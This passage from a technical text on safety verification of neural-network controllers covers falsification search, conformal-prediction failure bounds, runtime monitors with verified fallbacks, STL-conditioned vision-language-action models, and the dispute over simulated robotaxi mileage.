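When a proof is not feasible, engineers usually try falsification next. They choose which conditions may vary, such as the lead car's braking, the fog and the position of the sun. An optimiser picks values for these conditions, the simulator runs the network, and a monitor computes the STL robustness of the trace. The optimiser then tries values likely to give lower robustness, until the robustness is negative or the search reaches its limit.

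S-TaLiRo and Breach are MATLAB toolboxes for this kind of search. VerifAI does the same for systems with learned components and accepts scenes written in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. None of these tools requires access to the network's internals, so its size affects only the time each simulation takes. Even random scenes can expose many violations. In the RSS experiment described earlier, 229 of 1,000 highway scenes violated the rules.

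The robustness score helps the optimiser find a failure only if it changes before the failure occurs. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle and brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as its network detects the vehicle. The car needs 33 m to stop. The network detects the vehicle at 60 m in clear air, and fog shortens this distance by up to 40 m. The gap left when the car stops shrinks steadily as the fog thickens, so the optimiser can find a crash by reducing the score.

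Now suppose the network fails to detect the vehicle only when the sun is between 12 and 13 degrees above the horizon. The car stops with 27 m to spare at every other angle, so the score can't guide the search towards the failure. If the search picks angles at random between 0 and 90 degrees, it needs about 270 runs for a 95% chance of landing in that range. If the failure also requires a particular colour of vehicle and a wet road, the number of runs needed multiplies. Camera networks seem especially prone to such isolated failures.

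Random sampling can also miss failures that need a sequence of errors. Lin and colleagues tested a rover that steers around obstacles using uncertain position estimates. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state on a grid. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation found, probably because a crash required a run of errors in the same direction.

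*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses reachability to narrow the search. It first bounds the robustness of whole groups of behaviours, discards those that are certainly safe, and searches only the rest. This sped up the search by up to 98% on a water tank and a car engine. Both had conventional control programs with few state variables. A camera-based system would first need one of the image generators above.

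### From sampled runs to a probability

Conformal prediction turns the scores of sampled runs into a probability bound for a network of any size. The engineer draws n runs at random, computes the robustness of each and sorts the scores. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls below the k-th lowest sampled score with probability at most k/(n + 1).

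With 999 runs, the chance that the next run scores below all of them is at most 1 in 1,000. If the lowest score is positive, the next run has at most that chance of violating the formula. The method also gives margins, so if the tenth-lowest score is 0.4 m, the next run has at least a 99% chance of scoring 0.4 m or more.

This guarantee requires fewer runs than the 3,000 calculated earlier for the same rate because it is weaker. The 1-in-1,000 figure is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. A controller that violates the formula in one run in 1,000 would pass all 999 runs 37% of the time. An engineer who tests a controller only once before releasing it should do the 3,000 runs.

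Each sample has to be a whole run, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ten thousand images from one drive on a sunny afternoon are therefore not ten thousand independent samples.

These results also depend on deployment resembling the sample. Suppose 2% of real trips are in snow, the sample contained none, and the network fails in snow every time. The violation rate could then be 2.1% instead of 0.1%, and more runs without snow would not reveal the increase. The extension to shifted conditions mentioned earlier allows for a limited difference between the sample and deployment, but someone has to state in advance how large it can be.

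### Monitoring the car while it drives

A runtime monitor can be used without proving anything about the network. At each step, it predicts the next few seconds, evaluates the formula on the predicted trace and switches to a fallback, such as firm braking, if the robustness is too low. The fallback can be a small controller that uses only gap and speed, which the methods in earlier sections can verify. This is probably the most practical arrangement for very large networks, because the proof does not have to cover them as long as the monitor intervenes in time.

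The monitor must allow for prediction errors when it judges whether q will drop too low. The engineer can record the largest error in q in each of 999 test runs. With a probability of at least 99%, the largest error in the next run will not exceed the tenth-largest of these values. If that value is 1.5 m and the monitor predicts that q will drop to 11.2 m, the true value could be 9.7 m, so the monitor should act.

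With the brake lag used earlier, a car that commanded 4 m/s² of braking at equal speeds needed about 0.7 s to recover its gap. If processing the image and evaluating the formula take another 0.2 s, recovery takes about 0.9 s. The deadline then has to be 9 steps rather than 7, or the monitor has to intervene before q reaches 10. Assuming the response time was previously 0.5 s, the same 0.2 s raises the RSS distance at 30 m/s from 83 to 94 m.

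Earlier intervention causes more false alarms. A monitor that checks 10 times a second and wrongly intervenes once per 1,000 checks would brake the car unnecessarily every 100 seconds on average, which is dangerous in traffic.

The lane-change test by Lercher and Althoff, described earlier, applied this kind of check to a simulated car. Lin and colleagues used a similar rule for their rover, whose position error grows by 0.1 m per second in the dark. They worked out from the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation how long the rover could safely drive without headlights, and it switched them on only when that time ran out.

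A monitor on a camera-based car also has to evaluate the formula using an estimated gap to the lead car, not the true one. If the estimate comes from the same camera and the network has missed the lead car, the monitor wrongly reports that the formula is satisfied by a wide margin. A separate sensor, such as radar, makes this less likely.

### Models that take the formula as input

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot commands. In 2026, researchers began to give them temporal logic formulas too. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model with about 2.3 billion parameters to accept an STL formula along with the instruction. A small network encodes the formula's structure. The model first learns to imitate flights that satisfy the given formula, then learns to prefer them to similar flights that violate it.

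They tested it on a simulated quadcopter that had to visit places in a warehouse in a given order. The formulas also limited the quadcopter's position over time.

| Formulas | Satisfied, original model | Satisfied, Logic-VLA | Lowest robustness, Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | −1.62 |
| New thresholds and times | 50.0% | 74.8% | −3.79 |
| New structures | 56.8% | 82.0% | −2.46 |

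The original model never received the formulas and still satisfied about half of them by chance. Logic-VLA does much better, but it violates the formula in roughly one flight in five. The formula is one more input that makes some commands more likely, and nothing in the model checks the resulting trace. Verifying Logic-VLA would still require showing that every trace from the starting set satisfies the formula, and repeating this for each formula a user might enter.

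Training a controller to score higher on average robustness can lead to more violations. When Wang and colleagues rewarded high smoothed robustness directly and doubled the weight of that reward, the resulting controller's average robustness was nearly three times that of Logic-VLA, but it violated the formulas more often. It satisfied the formulas seen in training in 78.8% of flights but completed the original task in only 45.0%, whereas Logic-VLA completed it in 89.0%.

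Reaction time would be a serious problem on a road. In the tests, the model processed a new image only once every 40 commands, or every 4 s at 10 commands per second. A car at 30 m/s would travel 120 m in that time. The model could not reliably meet a deadline shorter than 4 s for an event it had not predicted.

Related models have the same limitation. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, give robot arms a temporal logic formula instead of a written instruction, and their model completed 62.3% of five-task sequences in one benchmark. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Perception and Planning*, generate a whole trajectory from camera images and an STL formula. Robustness is only part of their training loss, so the trajectory isn't guaranteed to satisfy the formula on new inputs, although they describe it as guaranteed. They also assume that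 the training data contain every kind of image content the robot will meet. Their version of STL doesn't allow nested temporal operators, so it can't express the cruise-control requirement.

These models do take a precise requirement at run time, as a formula. A monitor can check the driving against the same formula, which it couldn't do with an instruction such as "keep a safe distance".

### The dispute over simulated mileage

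Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, objects to how robotaxi companies argue for safety. In a Chinese-language interview, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), he discusses an American company's claim to have driven 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He considers such claims meaningless unless the company relates simulated miles to real ones and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

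Sifakis's deeper objection is that engineers have no criterion for deciding whether tests of a self-driving car have covered all the dangerous situations, as they do for conventional software. He concludes that there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He has an interest in the matter, because since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

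The interview doesn't name the American company. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) cites a headline that credits Waymo with 10 billion simulated miles. It also cites a paper on testing Waymo's collision avoidance, so mileage is not the only evidence about that system.

The best reply to Sifakis is that estimating a failure rate doesn't require a list of dangerous situations, because a random sample of driving contains each of them about as often as it occurs on the road. Ten billion accident-free miles would support a rate below one accident per 3.3 billion miles at 95% confidence. This reasoning works for real miles as long as the cars, the software and the roads stay the same, but not for simulated miles, because a developer chooses the scenes and may replay variations of the same few thousand. Sifakis is therefore right about simulated mileage, but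 his conclusion is too strong for a fleet with a long record on real roads.

He also seems to ask more of cars than engineers ask of software. A common criterion for software is that the tests run every line of code. Tests of a program that divides x by y can meet that criterion without ever trying y = 0, which would crash the program. Such criteria show where testing has been thin, but they don't prove that no dangerous case remains.

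Researchers have proposed criteria of this kind for cars. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 papers and found that 12 measured coverage of requirements, 8 of scenarios and 6 of situations. Twelve of the 26 didn't explicitly state that they used a criterion. Researchers haven't agreed on which of these partial measures would be enough.

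Sifakis suggests breaking driving into about 15 manoeuvres and verifying each one, then their combinations, which he expects to be harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three, not counting variations in traffic or weather.

Formal verification has its own coverage measure, the share of the starting set that has a proof. For a pole-balancing task, Geng and colleagues reported that 8.18% of the starting set was still undecided when time ran out. That figure is exact for positions and speeds, but there is no comparable figure for images because nobody can define the full set of images.
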